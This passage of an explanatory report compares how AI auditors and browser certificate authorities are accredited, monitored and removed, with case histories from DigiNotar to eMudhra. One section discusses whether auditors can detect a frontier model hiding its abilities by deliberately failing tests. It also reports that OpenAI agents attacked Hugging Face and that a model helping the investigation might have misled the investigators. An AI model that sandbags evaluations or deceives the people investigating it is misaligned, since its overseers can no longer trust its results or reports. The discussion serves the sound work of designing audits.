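The foundation charges firms nothing, so it does not depend on fees from those it admits. Accreditation lasts 12 months, which lets the foundation raise its requirements each year as methods improve. "Accreditation is not intended to suggest that one firm can test everything," Ng said, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. The foundation warns buyers that the assessment does not cover emergent risks or changes made to a system after the test.

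Alex Leung, co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts (inputs meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) against a client's system. He considers this a useful but insufficient start because a proper test must fit the application's tools, data and likely attackers. Leung's firm gains from a scheme that sets it apart from cheaper rivals, but one that checks competence in specific services could plausibly exclude the testers he describes.

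### The EU's two routes

Under the EU's AI Act, official auditors called notified bodies assess some high-risk systems. Most developers of systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and education, may assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems, whose developers need a notified body if they have not fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards recognised under EU law) or if no such standards exist. AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's own safety law, which often already requires a notified body.

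To become a notified body, an auditor applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It normally submits an accreditation certificate but can offer other evidence of competence. It must be independent of the developers it assesses and may not offer them consultancy. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the auditor is accredited, and two months if it is not. The Commission then gives the body a number and adds it to a public list. National authorities can later restrict, suspend or withdraw its status.

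This route combines accreditation with a licence, since only a notified body may carry out these assessments.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties that create demand for this work. The rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and in setting up national arrangements for assessment. These delays made each other worse because, without harmonised standards, every developer of a high-risk biometric system would have needed a notified body when countries were behind in designating them.

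The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so countries can use the extra time to build up their lists. The amendments also introduced codes for types of AI system. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that each designation now uses these codes to specify the only types a body may assess.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the Act, and notified bodies have no role there. Their developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. For models that pose systemic risks, the Code commits developers to having "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. An evaluator qualifies if it:

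- has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models
- has appropriate information security
- has agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see.

The developer decides which external evaluators qualify, without advance approval from an accreditor or authority. The EU's AI Office can question the choice when it reviews the developer's safety report. A developer can go without an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

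The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer with a demanding idea of "adequately qualified" could end up with no outside evaluator. A public list of approved evaluators would make that outcome harder to justify.

The Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, including members of a scientific panel. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the panel began in June with 60 members and can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel gives the Commission evaluators that no developer chose, but it is not a list for developers to hire from.

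### A hard case: can a model conceal its abilities?

Suppose UKAS has accredited Northgate to certify AI management systems, and a developer asks Northgate whether a new frontier model can hide its abilities, for example by deliberately failing a test of its hacking skills.

Under its accreditation, Northgate can check whether the developer has identified concealment as a risk, put someone in charge of it, run the planned tests and acted on the results. It cannot issue an accredited opinion on whether those tests would catch a model that was hiding something. Northgate may employ an evaluator who could judge this soundly, but UKAS has never examined that work. A report that put "accredited by UKAS" above a conclusion about concealment would therefore mislead its readers.

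In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI makes the same distinction between a company's processes and its systems' behaviour. Brown cites the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, but there were hardly any criteria for auditing the actual behaviour of algorithms, so each firm developed its own.

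Defenders of accreditation can reply that an accredited firm can extend its scope to new kinds of work. In August 2026 CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for security testing of AI, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*. SecurityBrief reported that applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or apply for both together. Northgate could likewise add model testing to its scope, and the accreditor could reuse what it already knows about the firm's independence and record-keeping.

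But CREST was extending an established practice, whereas AI auditing has no settled method for detecting concealment. Even for ordinary testing of generative AI, the first international standard on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) was only a proposal in April 2026, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Concealment is harder to test for because a model that hides a skill can get the same low score as a model that lacks it.

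The tools auditors use can also make their findings less reliable. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between the agents. TNW reported that the investigators could not rule out that this model had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack.

An accreditor could partly compensate for the lack of a method by testing applicants' results. It could give them several models, some trained to hide a known ability, and count how many they identified correctly. Laboratories already take similar proficiency tests, analysing samples whose contents the organiser knows. An auditor that failed would not deserve accreditation for this work, but passing would show that it can find abilities that people hid on purpose. Nobody yet knows how well that predicts success with a model that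 learned to hide its abilities by itself.

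## How browsers admit and monitor certificate authorities

Schemes for recognising AI auditors are so new that few have had to deal with a bad auditor. Browser makers, by contrast, have kept trust lists of certificate authorities since the 1990s, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, maintains its list mostly in public.

### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser tells the bank from an impostor by checking a certificate that the bank obtained earlier:

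1. The bank creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to a certificate authority, asking for a certificate for its domain name.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the website.
3. The authority signs a certificate that links the domain name to the public key.
4. When a customer connects, the bank's server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser then traces the signature back to a root certificate on its list.

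A root certificate is an authority's top-level certificate. The authority uses it to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign websites' certificates. One authority may own several roots, and a browser maker approves each root separately.

The signature shows that an authority on the browser's list approved the certificate, but the browser doesn't normally check whether the bank chose that authority. Mozilla's *CA/Application Process* warns applicants that the world will normally trust them to identify any website. A criminal can therefore impersonate a bank with a certificate from the most careless authority on the list, even if the bank bought its own from the most careful. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates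 for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* explains that an attacker with a false certificate also needs some control over the victim's network connection. The most likely attacks are therefore either very local, such as on public wifi, or very broad, by governments. An attacker with both the certificate and control of the connection can show the victim a fake bank website that the browser accepts as real.

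Websites usually pay the authority that vouches for them, though some authorities, such as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, charge nothing. A careless check can harm the website's visitors, who have no say in which authority it uses. An authority thus has a commercial reason to keep its checks quick and its customers happy. The pressure is strongest when it has to revoke (cancel) a faulty certificate and the customer wants more time to replace it. Mozilla's Root Store Policy allows no exceptions to the deadlines for revoking website certificates. Since September 2025, it has also required authorities' contracts to oblige customers to cooperate. Mozilla can insist on these rules because few websites would pay for a certificate that browsers reject.

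### Admission to Mozilla's root programme

Mozilla's decisions affect more than Firefox because other companies build its list of trusted certificate authorities into their own products. The current rules are in version 3.1 of Mozilla's Root Store Policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

An authority has to start preparing for admission when it creates the keys for its root certificate. An auditor must witness the key generation and write a report on it, and audits must then cover the keys continuously, with reports at least once a year. Anyone who copied the private key could sign certificates in the authority's name, and a gap in the audits would give Mozilla less reason to believe that no copy exists. Mozilla now also rejects roots whose keys were more than five years old when the authority applied.

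The authority then files its request in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several browser and operating-system makers share, and in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker. Everything it submits must be public. A newcomer must explain why it needs its own root, since it could often work under an authority already on the list. An applicant that wants to certify websites must also show that it can issue certificates automatically, by renewing the certificates on public test sites at least every 30 days.

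A reviewer from Mozilla or another CCADB member checks the documents. Under Mozilla's *CA/Application Verification*, the reviewer confirms that an independent third party carried out the audit, that the audit is no more than a year old, and that it covers the kinds of certificate the applicant wants to issue. If the audit report came from the applicant, the reviewer finds the auditor's contact details independently and asks the auditor whether the report is genuine.

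The application then goes through six weeks of public discussion on a CCADB mailing list. A reviewer compares the applicant's published practices with the rules in detail, and the applicant has to answer questions from anyone. If the applicant is a newcomer, Mozilla wants comments from at least two people who have reviewed the request, although "I have reviewed this request and find nothing of concern" is enough. Most of these reviewers are volunteers, and Mozilla describes help with reviewing as its most pressing need. Open discussion lets competitors and researchers raise problems that Mozilla's own staff might miss, but people with the right knowledge may not take part.

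After the discussion, its leader summarises any unanswered objections. Mozilla announces whether it intends to approve the request, waits a week for final objections, then decides. An applicant that disagrees can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Mozilla adds approved roots to its software in batches, about every three months.

The process typically takes a new authority up to two years. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 inclusion requests in March 2026, of which 10 were waiting for the applicant to supply data and 15 for a reviewer to verify it. Only one was in public discussion, although CCADB's rules allow three at once. Mozilla charges no fee for inclusion, so it earns nothing by admitting more authorities.

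### Grounds for refusal

Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* sets out when Mozilla should refuse an applicant, or remove an authority that is already on the list. The grounds that suffice by themselves include:

- reasonable suspicion of close ties to a company that distributes spyware or engages in covert surveillance or cyber espionage
- signs that the authority deliberately broke the rules, lied about a problem or hid its full extent
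- repeated errors in issuing certificates that the authority said it had fixed, or failure to find and correct the root cause
- inability to sign a contract with a company based in the United States.

Other facts count against an applicant when several occur together, such as an address that is only a mail drop, an auditor with no experience of certificate authorities, and evasive answers about who controls the company. Mozilla also lists warning signs that an applicant can fix, such as gaps between audits or slow replies to questions. If the applicant doesn't improve, Mozilla will refuse the request.

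Much of this list concerns honesty and ownership. An authority could have excellent engineers and clean audits and still be dangerous if its owner wanted to spy on people. But outsiders can't easily check ownership. In the public discussion *Root Inclusion Completeness Checks* (2022), one participant called ownership "nigh impossible to prove", because companies with interlocking ownership might hold most of an authority's unlisted shares.

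Mozilla keeps wide discretion over which certificate authorities it admits. It can act on reasonable suspicion, refuse applicants for reasons that aren't on its list, and decline to explain its decisions. This prevents bad applicants from getting in just by meeting the letter of the rules, but it leaves honest applicants little protection beyond the appeal if Mozilla suspects them by mistake.

### How the other programmes differ

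Google, Apple and Microsoft keep their own lists of trusted authorities for their browsers and operating systems. They use the CCADB too, but each decides alone and on its own timetable, so an authority can be on one list and missing from another.

Much like Mozilla, Google requires an authority to offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of trusting it. Mozilla consults the public when it changes its rules, whereas Google sent drafts of its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) to the authorities on its list. More than 20 authorities sent about 80 questions on the first draft, and Google published the final version 109 days after sending that draft. This account comes from the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). In the forum, authorities and browser makers agree on common minimum standards, called the Baseline Requirements.

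Apple (2026) releases changes to its list twice a year, around March and September, after making final decisions by the end of January and the end of June. It also asks authorities to justify additional roots. In March 2026, it was proposing that authorities seek its approval before letting a third party operate a new certificate authority under a root Apple already trusts.

Microsoft was moving its communication with certificate authorities to Bugzilla, which would make more of it public. It also planned to require authorities to support automatic certificate issuance, as Google already did.

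Certificate authorities spend time and money meeting the requirements of separate lists. At the March meeting, one authority's representative asked the programmes to coordinate better because their requirements for policy documents were diverging. Separate lists do benefit users, since a mistake by one list keeper doesn't automatically expose everyone.

### Audits and incident reports

Once Mozilla has admitted a root, audits must continue until Mozilla stops trusting the root's key. Each audit must cover a period that starts where the previous one ended. An inspection on a single day can confirm that an authority has corrected a fault, but it can't replace the annual audit.

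Under the database's current policy (CCADB, 2026), software reads each audit statement and checks its format, and the database alerts browser makers to gaps between audits. The statement must list every incident that occurred or remained open during the audit period. Auditors may not describe a breach as an "observation" or an "opportunity for improvement". Each certificate authority must also complete a yearly self-assessment that compares its policies with the industry's rules.

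Audit statements contain little about how auditors reach their conclusions. The committee that runs the CCADB wanted auditors to disclose in these statements how they choose the samples they test. At the March meeting, Tim Crawford of the accounting firm BDO objected that authorities' records vary widely and that it might not be possible to confirm the full population of certificates. The committee agreed to drop the requirement until it had a better definition.

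Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* has since introduced another way for Mozilla to see more of the auditor's work, the Detailed Controls Report. In it, the auditor describes the authority's controls, the tests of those controls and the results. Authorities that certify websites will need one for audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027. The reports will be confidential, but an authority must give Mozilla its latest one within 30 days of a request.

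Between audits, Mozilla relies heavily on public incident reports. An incident is any failure to follow the browser makers' rules, the Baseline Requirements or the authority's own published policies. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) encourage anyone with credible evidence to file a report, and the authority must then respond in public. Serious vulnerabilities go to Mozilla confidentially first, under Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure*. These are the main deadlines:

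| What the authority must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell Mozilla about a serious vulnerability | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Publish a first incident report, or answer an outsider's | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| Publish the full incident report | 14 days after the first disclosure |
| Reply to questions and comments | 7 days |
| Upload the audit statement and the self-assessment | 92 days after the audit period ends |

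The full report must explain the root causes of the failure and why the authority didn't detect it earlier, and list corrective actions with due dates. The authority can request closure only after completing those actions and answering outstanding questions.

Certificate authorities report even trivial failures. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt filed a report on itself because its policy document lacked a newly required statement that it followed the browser makers' policies. In January, the Chinese authority CFCA filed an incident report because it had filed an earlier one 14 days late. Such reports let Mozilla see how an authority behaves after a mistake while little is at stake. Mozilla looks for authorities that take responsibility, act urgently and find the cause, and it treats deception or concealment as a warning sign. The quality of the reports matters more than their number, and an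 authority that reports nothing may not be checking for mistakes.

Mozilla counted about 160 incidents in the 12 months to June 2025, according to the CA/Browser Forum (2025). Of the 75 compliance cases in Wilson's March 2026 update, only 17 concern wrongly issued certificates, while 19 are audit findings and 14 are disclosure failures, such as missing or incorrect information in the database. Wilson also observed that fewer problems now come from human mistakes and more from badly designed automation. Automation errors could spread further because an automated system repeats the same fault until someone notices.

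The number of removals is a poor measure of misconduct. Wilson listed 33 changes to Mozilla's list for the spring of 2026, including 13 that would remove a root completely and 19 that would end a root's trust for either websites or email. These changes mostly retire old roots or separate website certificates from email certificates. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, roots lose their trust for websites once their keys are more than 15 years old. In March, 70 roots still served both websites and email, and Mozilla wants each of them to serve only one by the end of 2028.

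### Certificate Transparency

Audits and self-reports depend largely on an authority's own records. Certificate Transparency provides public logs of the certificates that authorities issue, which anyone can check. The DigiNotar break-in prompted its introduction.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually sends a draft, called a precertificate, to logs run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, and the authority includes the timestamps with the certificate. Many browsers reject certificates without proof from at least two logs. Desktop Firefox has enforced this system, known as Certificate Transparency, since version 135. The logs are append-only, so deleting or altering an old entry would leave cryptographic evidence.

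The logs make a wrongly issued certificate much harder to hide, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. A website's owner can search them for certificates in its name that it didn't request. An authority can't excuse a bad entry by saying it never issued the final certificate, because Mozilla treats a logged precertificate as a binding intent to issue the certificate.

In September 2025, outsiders used the logs to expose errors by Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina had issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that runs a service there. Millions of devices use that service to look up websites. Fina said it had been running internal tests and had entered the addresses incorrectly.

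A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three that were still valid and linked to their public records. Youfu Zhang didn't need access to Fina's systems, because the records showed both the authority and the address, and Cloudflare is widely known to operate 1.1.1.1. Other readers then searched for more of Fina's certificates and, by the next day, had found one for an address assigned to Oracle and several for names that were invalid because they contained spaces or an underscore.

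Microsoft, which had Fina on its list, started blocking the certificates on the evening of 3 September, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack.

An annual audit would probably have missed these certificates, because auditors work from samples and Fina issued only 12 such certificates in 18 months, revoking four within five minutes. Even an audit that found them would have been slow, because the auditor's statement may not appear until 92 days after the audit year ends. For a bad certificate issued on the first day of that year, the delay would be about 15 months.

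But the evidence had been in the logs for a long time before anyone acted on it. Cloudflare sells monitoring of these logs, yet its system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The system also produced so many alerts about other certificates that Cloudflare hadn't turned it on for all its own domains. Cloudflare's staff then mishandled two private reports before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team.

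Cloudflare also said the certificates were detected by luck. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and any of those programs that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. The damage was limited because Fina had never been part of Mozilla's programme, and Chrome, Android and Apple devices didn't trust it by default either.

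The logs show which certificates an authority has issued, but not how well it guards its private keys or trains the staff who approve requests. For evidence of those practices, browser makers still depend on auditors, whom the authority hires and pays.

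## How browsers remove certificate authorities

Most incidents don't lead browser makers to remove a certificate authority from their lists. Ryan Hurst, who has worked with certificate authorities for over two decades, estimates that browser makers distrust one about every 15 months. They have milder sanctions for other failures.

### From a demand for repairs to removal

Browser makers have four main sanctions, from mildest to most severe:

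1. **A demand for remediation.** The browser maker asks for a public incident report and a plan to fix the problem. It can also require a new audit after the repair, or more frequent audits.
2. **Limits on what the authority may issue.** The browser stops trusting a root for websites but keeps it for email, blocks one intermediate certificate, or accepts certificates only for certain domains. Google threatened two authorities with the last of these, called name constraints, in Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025).
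3. **A cut-off date.** The browser rejects certificates issued after a set date and keeps accepting older ones.
4. **Immediate removal.** The browser rejects every certificate under the root, including those on working websites.

Mozilla publishes a non-binding guide to the minimum response for each kind of failure. If an authority wrongly issues a few website certificates and can list them all, Mozilla starts by requesting an incident report. If nobody knows how many bad certificates exist, Mozilla distrusts the intermediate and root certificates behind them, because it can't block certificates one by one without a list. It also considers whether the authority behaved recklessly or tried to cover up the problem, and whether a sanction would hurt users more than the original threat.

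### How a cut-off date spares existing websites

When a browser removes a root at once, visitors to every website that depends on it see a full-page security warning. Browsers can avoid this by setting a cut-off date and still accepting certificates issued before it. A bank that bought its certificate before the date can use it until it expires, then buy the next one from another authority. Meanwhile, the distrusted authority can no longer sell new certificates that work in the browser, so it loses its business. By 2021, website certificates could last no more than 398 days, so a cut-off would end an authority's role within about 13 months.

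A milder option than immediate removal matters most for a large authority, because removing it immediately could disrupt thousands of websites. Security experts told DIGITIMES that users who see many browser warnings on honest sites may also start to ignore the warnings. Without a milder option, a browser maker might hesitate to act against a large authority.

The browser needs a reliable way to tell when an authority issued a certificate. Each certificate contains a start date, but the authority sets it and can backdate it. Chrome therefore uses the earliest signed timestamp from the Certificate Transparency logs, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). An authority would need help from a log's operator to falsify that timestamp.

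Website owners can delay switching authorities by buying one last certificate from the distrusted authority just before the cut-off date. Companies can also override Chrome's decision on their own computers by installing the authority's root certificate. The main weakness of a cut-off is that older certificates stay trusted, including any that an attacker has already obtained, so it is a poor response to a break-in.

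### Five removals from 2011 to 2024

#### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In July 2011, it discovered that attackers had broken into its systems. The attackers had created false certificates for Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, Skype and others, according to ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*. DigiNotar revoked the ones it could identify but told neither the browser makers nor the public.

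About six weeks later, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced action against DigiNotar within about a day of learning of the false certificate.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for it. Mozilla ended the exemption within days, after the government withdrew its assurance that the certificates were safe. Investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not establish the exact total because DigiNotar's logs were poor. The company went bankrupt that September.

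#### WoSign and StartCom

Mozilla stopped trusting WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, for dishonesty. Browser makers had banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, from the start of 2016. WoSign kept issuing them and backdated them to December 2015. Mozilla's rules also required WoSign to disclose that it had bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, and it did not.

Mozilla and outside researchers assembled the evidence against WoSign and StartCom in a public discussion that began in August 2016. Two months later, Mozilla announced that it would reject certificates from either authority dated after 21 October. Firefox had to rely on the dates in the certificates, which WoSign had already falsified, so Mozilla warned that it would remove the roots at once if it caught any more backdating. Mozilla removed the disabled roots in Firefox 58, in early 2018. StartCom had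 by then closed its certificate business.

#### Symantec

Symantec was a far larger certificate authority, and Google estimated that its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in 2015. Symantec let partner companies check applicants and issue certificates in its name, but it supervised them poorly. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found wrongly issued test certificates in the public logs, and the inquiry that followed traced them to a South Korean partner.

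Google concluded that the failures cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrongly issued. The figures measure different things because Google counted certificates whose checks it could no longer rely on, even if their details were correct.

Google proposed in March 2017 to stop trusting Symantec certificates in stages, and settled the plan that summer. Chrome stopped accepting the oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018. Mozilla postponed the last stage of its own plan because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, which issued replacement certificates.

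#### TrustCor

In early November 2022, Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, and others raised concerns about who was behind TrustCor, a certificate authority whose address was a mail drop in Toronto. gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers* (2022) reports that TrustCor had the same corporate officers as Measurement Systems, a company that distributed spyware for Android phones, and that a test version of TrustCor's email product contained the spyware code.

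Measurement Systems was an affiliate of Packet Forensics, which had offered police a way to intercept encrypted connections, according to IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022). Such interception requires false certificates, so a cooperative certificate authority would have been very useful to Packet Forensics.

Nobody showed that TrustCor had wrongly issued a certificate. A TrustCor representative took part in the public discussion, and the company dismissed the allegations as "rumour and innuendo", but the discussion established that the ties had existed until at least 2021. Within a month, Mozilla announced that it would reject TrustCor certificates issued after 30 November. Microsoft set its cutoff at 1 November and gave the discussion group no explanation. Both browser makers left TrustCor's older certificates working, which suggests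 they worried more about what TrustCor might do than about the certificates it had already issued.

#### Entrust

Entrust, a long-established authority, accumulated failures in public incident reports over several years, though no single one was a scandal on the scale of DigiNotar's. In March 2024, for example, it kept issuing certificates that it knew broke a rule while arguing that the rule was wrong. Mozilla compiled a public list of Entrust's failures that spring.

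Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. RestorePrivacy's *Google Chrome to Stop Loading Sites Using Entrust Certificates in November* attributes the decision to compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, which had eroded Google's confidence in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity. The decision covered nine Entrust roots, including those of its AffirmTrust brand. Google first set the cut-off at 31 October, giving websites four months to prepare. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025) reports that Apple and Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates, and that Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo, another authority.

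### Removals in 2025 and 2026

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. Google said that over the past year it had seen a worrying pattern of compliance failures and a lack of measurable progress after incidents.

Most of the known faults were unspectacular. Netlock had gone more than a year without disclosing an intermediate certificate in the shared database, and had missed required weekly updates on an incident. Chunghwa had issued 247 certificates with incorrectly structured names and had been slow to revoke a faulty certificate. None of this proves that anyone impersonated a website. Apple had already distrusted one of Netlock's roots in November 2024.

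The decision caused alarm in Taiwan because Chunghwa builds networks for most government agencies. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the legislator Ko Ju-chun called it a "nuclear disaster" for digital trust and pointed out that Chrome had 65% of the world market. Chunghwa acknowledged that it had failed to complete some security procedures. In September, the certificate authority GlobalSign told Mozilla's public mailing list that it planned to provide reselling services to Chunghwa. Such an arrangement would let Chunghwa keep its customers by selling them certificates backed by another authority's roots.

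Google also enforces rules on how an authority organises its certificates. Chrome requires a separate hierarchy used only for website certificates. In July 2026, Google notified the authority Firmaprofesional that some intermediate certificates under its root broke this rule, according to the incident report *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026).

#### eMudhra

The most serious recent case began on 17 October 2026, when a researcher known as Wayne was checking certificates in the shared database and found that eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian authority, had very weak private keys. Such a key should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that each of these keys was below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could recover the keys from the public certificates in under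 a second and use six of the eight to forge a certificate for any website.

Wayne signed a message with each key as proof and sent his report to the browser makers and eMudhra. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* reports that Firefox blocked the certificates within three hours. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

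Removing eMudhra's root would not have been enough, because Sectigo had also signed the intermediate certificates, a practice called cross-signing. Browsers could therefore trace them to a Sectigo root. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome avoided this problem by blocking the intermediates' keys, which covered every certificate that used them.

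On 20 October, Mozilla also announced the emergency removal of the eMudhra root above the weak intermediates. Google later did the same. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, although it had issued none of them with the weak keys. Two days later, the company announced that it was leaving the website certificate business. Its shares had fallen 40% in two days, although that business brought in only 1% of its revenue, according to *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026).

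The browser makers then had to decide about eMudhra's other website root, G1. The company had told them in October that its remaining keys were safe. In November, it withdrew that assurance for eight of them because staff had moved them through a computer's ordinary memory, outside the protective hardware. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* traces the original flaw to one line of a script that eMudhra's staff had written for the same transfer. The flaw had remained for about 18 months, through two rounds of audits.

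Google acted on G1 because eMudhra's answers had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. It set a cut-off of 16 November in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* and reserved the right to act faster if it learned of new risks. Mozilla used the same date. Apple was harsher and, according to eMudhra, stopped accepting G1 certificates of any age on 30 November.

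Reports conflict on Microsoft's terms for removing eMudhra's roots. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1* (2026) cites a Microsoft notice that Edge would drop four roots on 16 November, while iTnews reports ten roots across Windows, Edge and Azure. But Lautier, in *Safari bloque des sites légitimes ?*, describes the milder cut-off that Google and Mozilla chose.

Some customers had to move twice. On 28 October, eMudhra reported that a group of US customers with about 30,800 certificates had switched to G1, which browsers stopped trusting for new certificates less than three weeks later. In mid-November, about 60 universities still had more than 8,000 certificates to replace. Stanford and Cornell warned students that some of their sites might show errors.

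Investigators have found no sign that anyone misused the weak keys. The remaining danger is that apps, payment terminals and other devices that do not receive browser updates may keep trusting the weak intermediates for years.

### Loss of confidence as the standard

DigiNotar's false certificates did damage, but most of the later removals did not depend on proof of harm. Browser makers removed TrustCor for its connections, Entrust for repeated failures and broken promises, and eMudhra's G1 root because the company could not show that it had handled its keys safely. In effect, an authority has to keep showing that it can be trusted, and browser makers can act once they no longer believe what it tells them.

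Google requires that a certificate authority's value to users exceed its risk. This is hard for any single authority to meet, because its customers can usually buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere, while a serious failure could expose every website. Harm is also hard to detect. DigiNotar's break-in became public only because one user noticed a warning, and eMudhra's keys were open to anyone for 18 months.

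Mozilla looks at a certificate authority's whole record when it suspects continuing neglect or incompetence. It can publish a list of the authority's known problems and ask the community how to respond, as it did with Camerfirma, a Spanish authority, in December 2020 and January 2021. Wilson (2021), in *Browser News*, reported that, as a result, Mozilla would stop trusting two Camerfirma roots for websites in a Firefox release due that April, and had set a cut-off of 1 March for email certificates from Camerfirma's older roots.

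In Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, Hurst defends removing certificate authorities for patterns of failure. He argues that small incidents are signs of deeper problems when an authority gives shallow explanations, repeats its mistakes or doesn't make the repairs it promised. A missed weekly update is harmless on its own, but an authority that can't meet a simple deadline in a minor incident may also be slow to respond when someone steals its keys.

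#### The complaint about discretion

Certificate authorities and their customers object that browser makers have too much discretion. Google identified no specific incidents in its announcement about Chunghwa and Netlock, so readers could not tell which faults mattered most or how many Google would have accepted. Browser makers also reach different decisions from the same public record. Economic Daily News, cited by DIGITIMES, warned that users get confused when one browser blocks a site and others do not.

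A removed authority cannot appeal to an independent tribunal. It can argue its case in the public forums and apply again later, but the browser maker decides both times. Google has a further conflict of interest because it runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, which competes for some of the same websites. A wrongful removal would be hard to undo because customers leave as soon as they hear of it.

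Browser makers reply that they are protecting users, not punishing anyone. Mozilla says it decides which roots to include based on the risk to typical users of its products. Hurst adds that authorities agreed to the requirements when they joined, so they can't ask for an exception during an incident. The evidence is also largely public, so outsiders can judge whether a decision was reasonable. Because Apple, Google and Mozilla all acted against Entrust, it is less likely that one company's commercial interest or mistake explained the outcome.

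The argument for removing an authority without a hearing is strongest in an emergency. Firefox could not have blocked eMudhra's keys within three hours if the company had been entitled to a hearing first. The argument is weaker in slow cases such as Chunghwa's, where Google had watched a pattern develop for a year and then gave two months' notice. Google could have listed the incidents it relied on, and even let an outside reviewer examine them, without leaving users exposed longer.

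### Whether size protects an authority

The DigiNotar and Symantec cases suggest that browser makers may act more slowly when more websites depend on a certificate authority. They moved against DigiNotar within about a day of learning of a false certificate, and rejected its existing certificates almost at once. Symantec's customers had until October 2018 to replace their certificates, 21 months after Ayer discovered that Symantec had issued some improperly. Mozilla then extended the deadline, citing the number of websites affected as a reason.

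But the two authorities had also failed in different ways. Attackers held an unknown number of DigiNotar's certificates and were using at least one against people in Iran, so any delay left users exposed. Symantec's supervision was poor, but nobody had shown that an attacker was exploiting it. A small authority with Symantec's faults might also have received a gradual phase-out.

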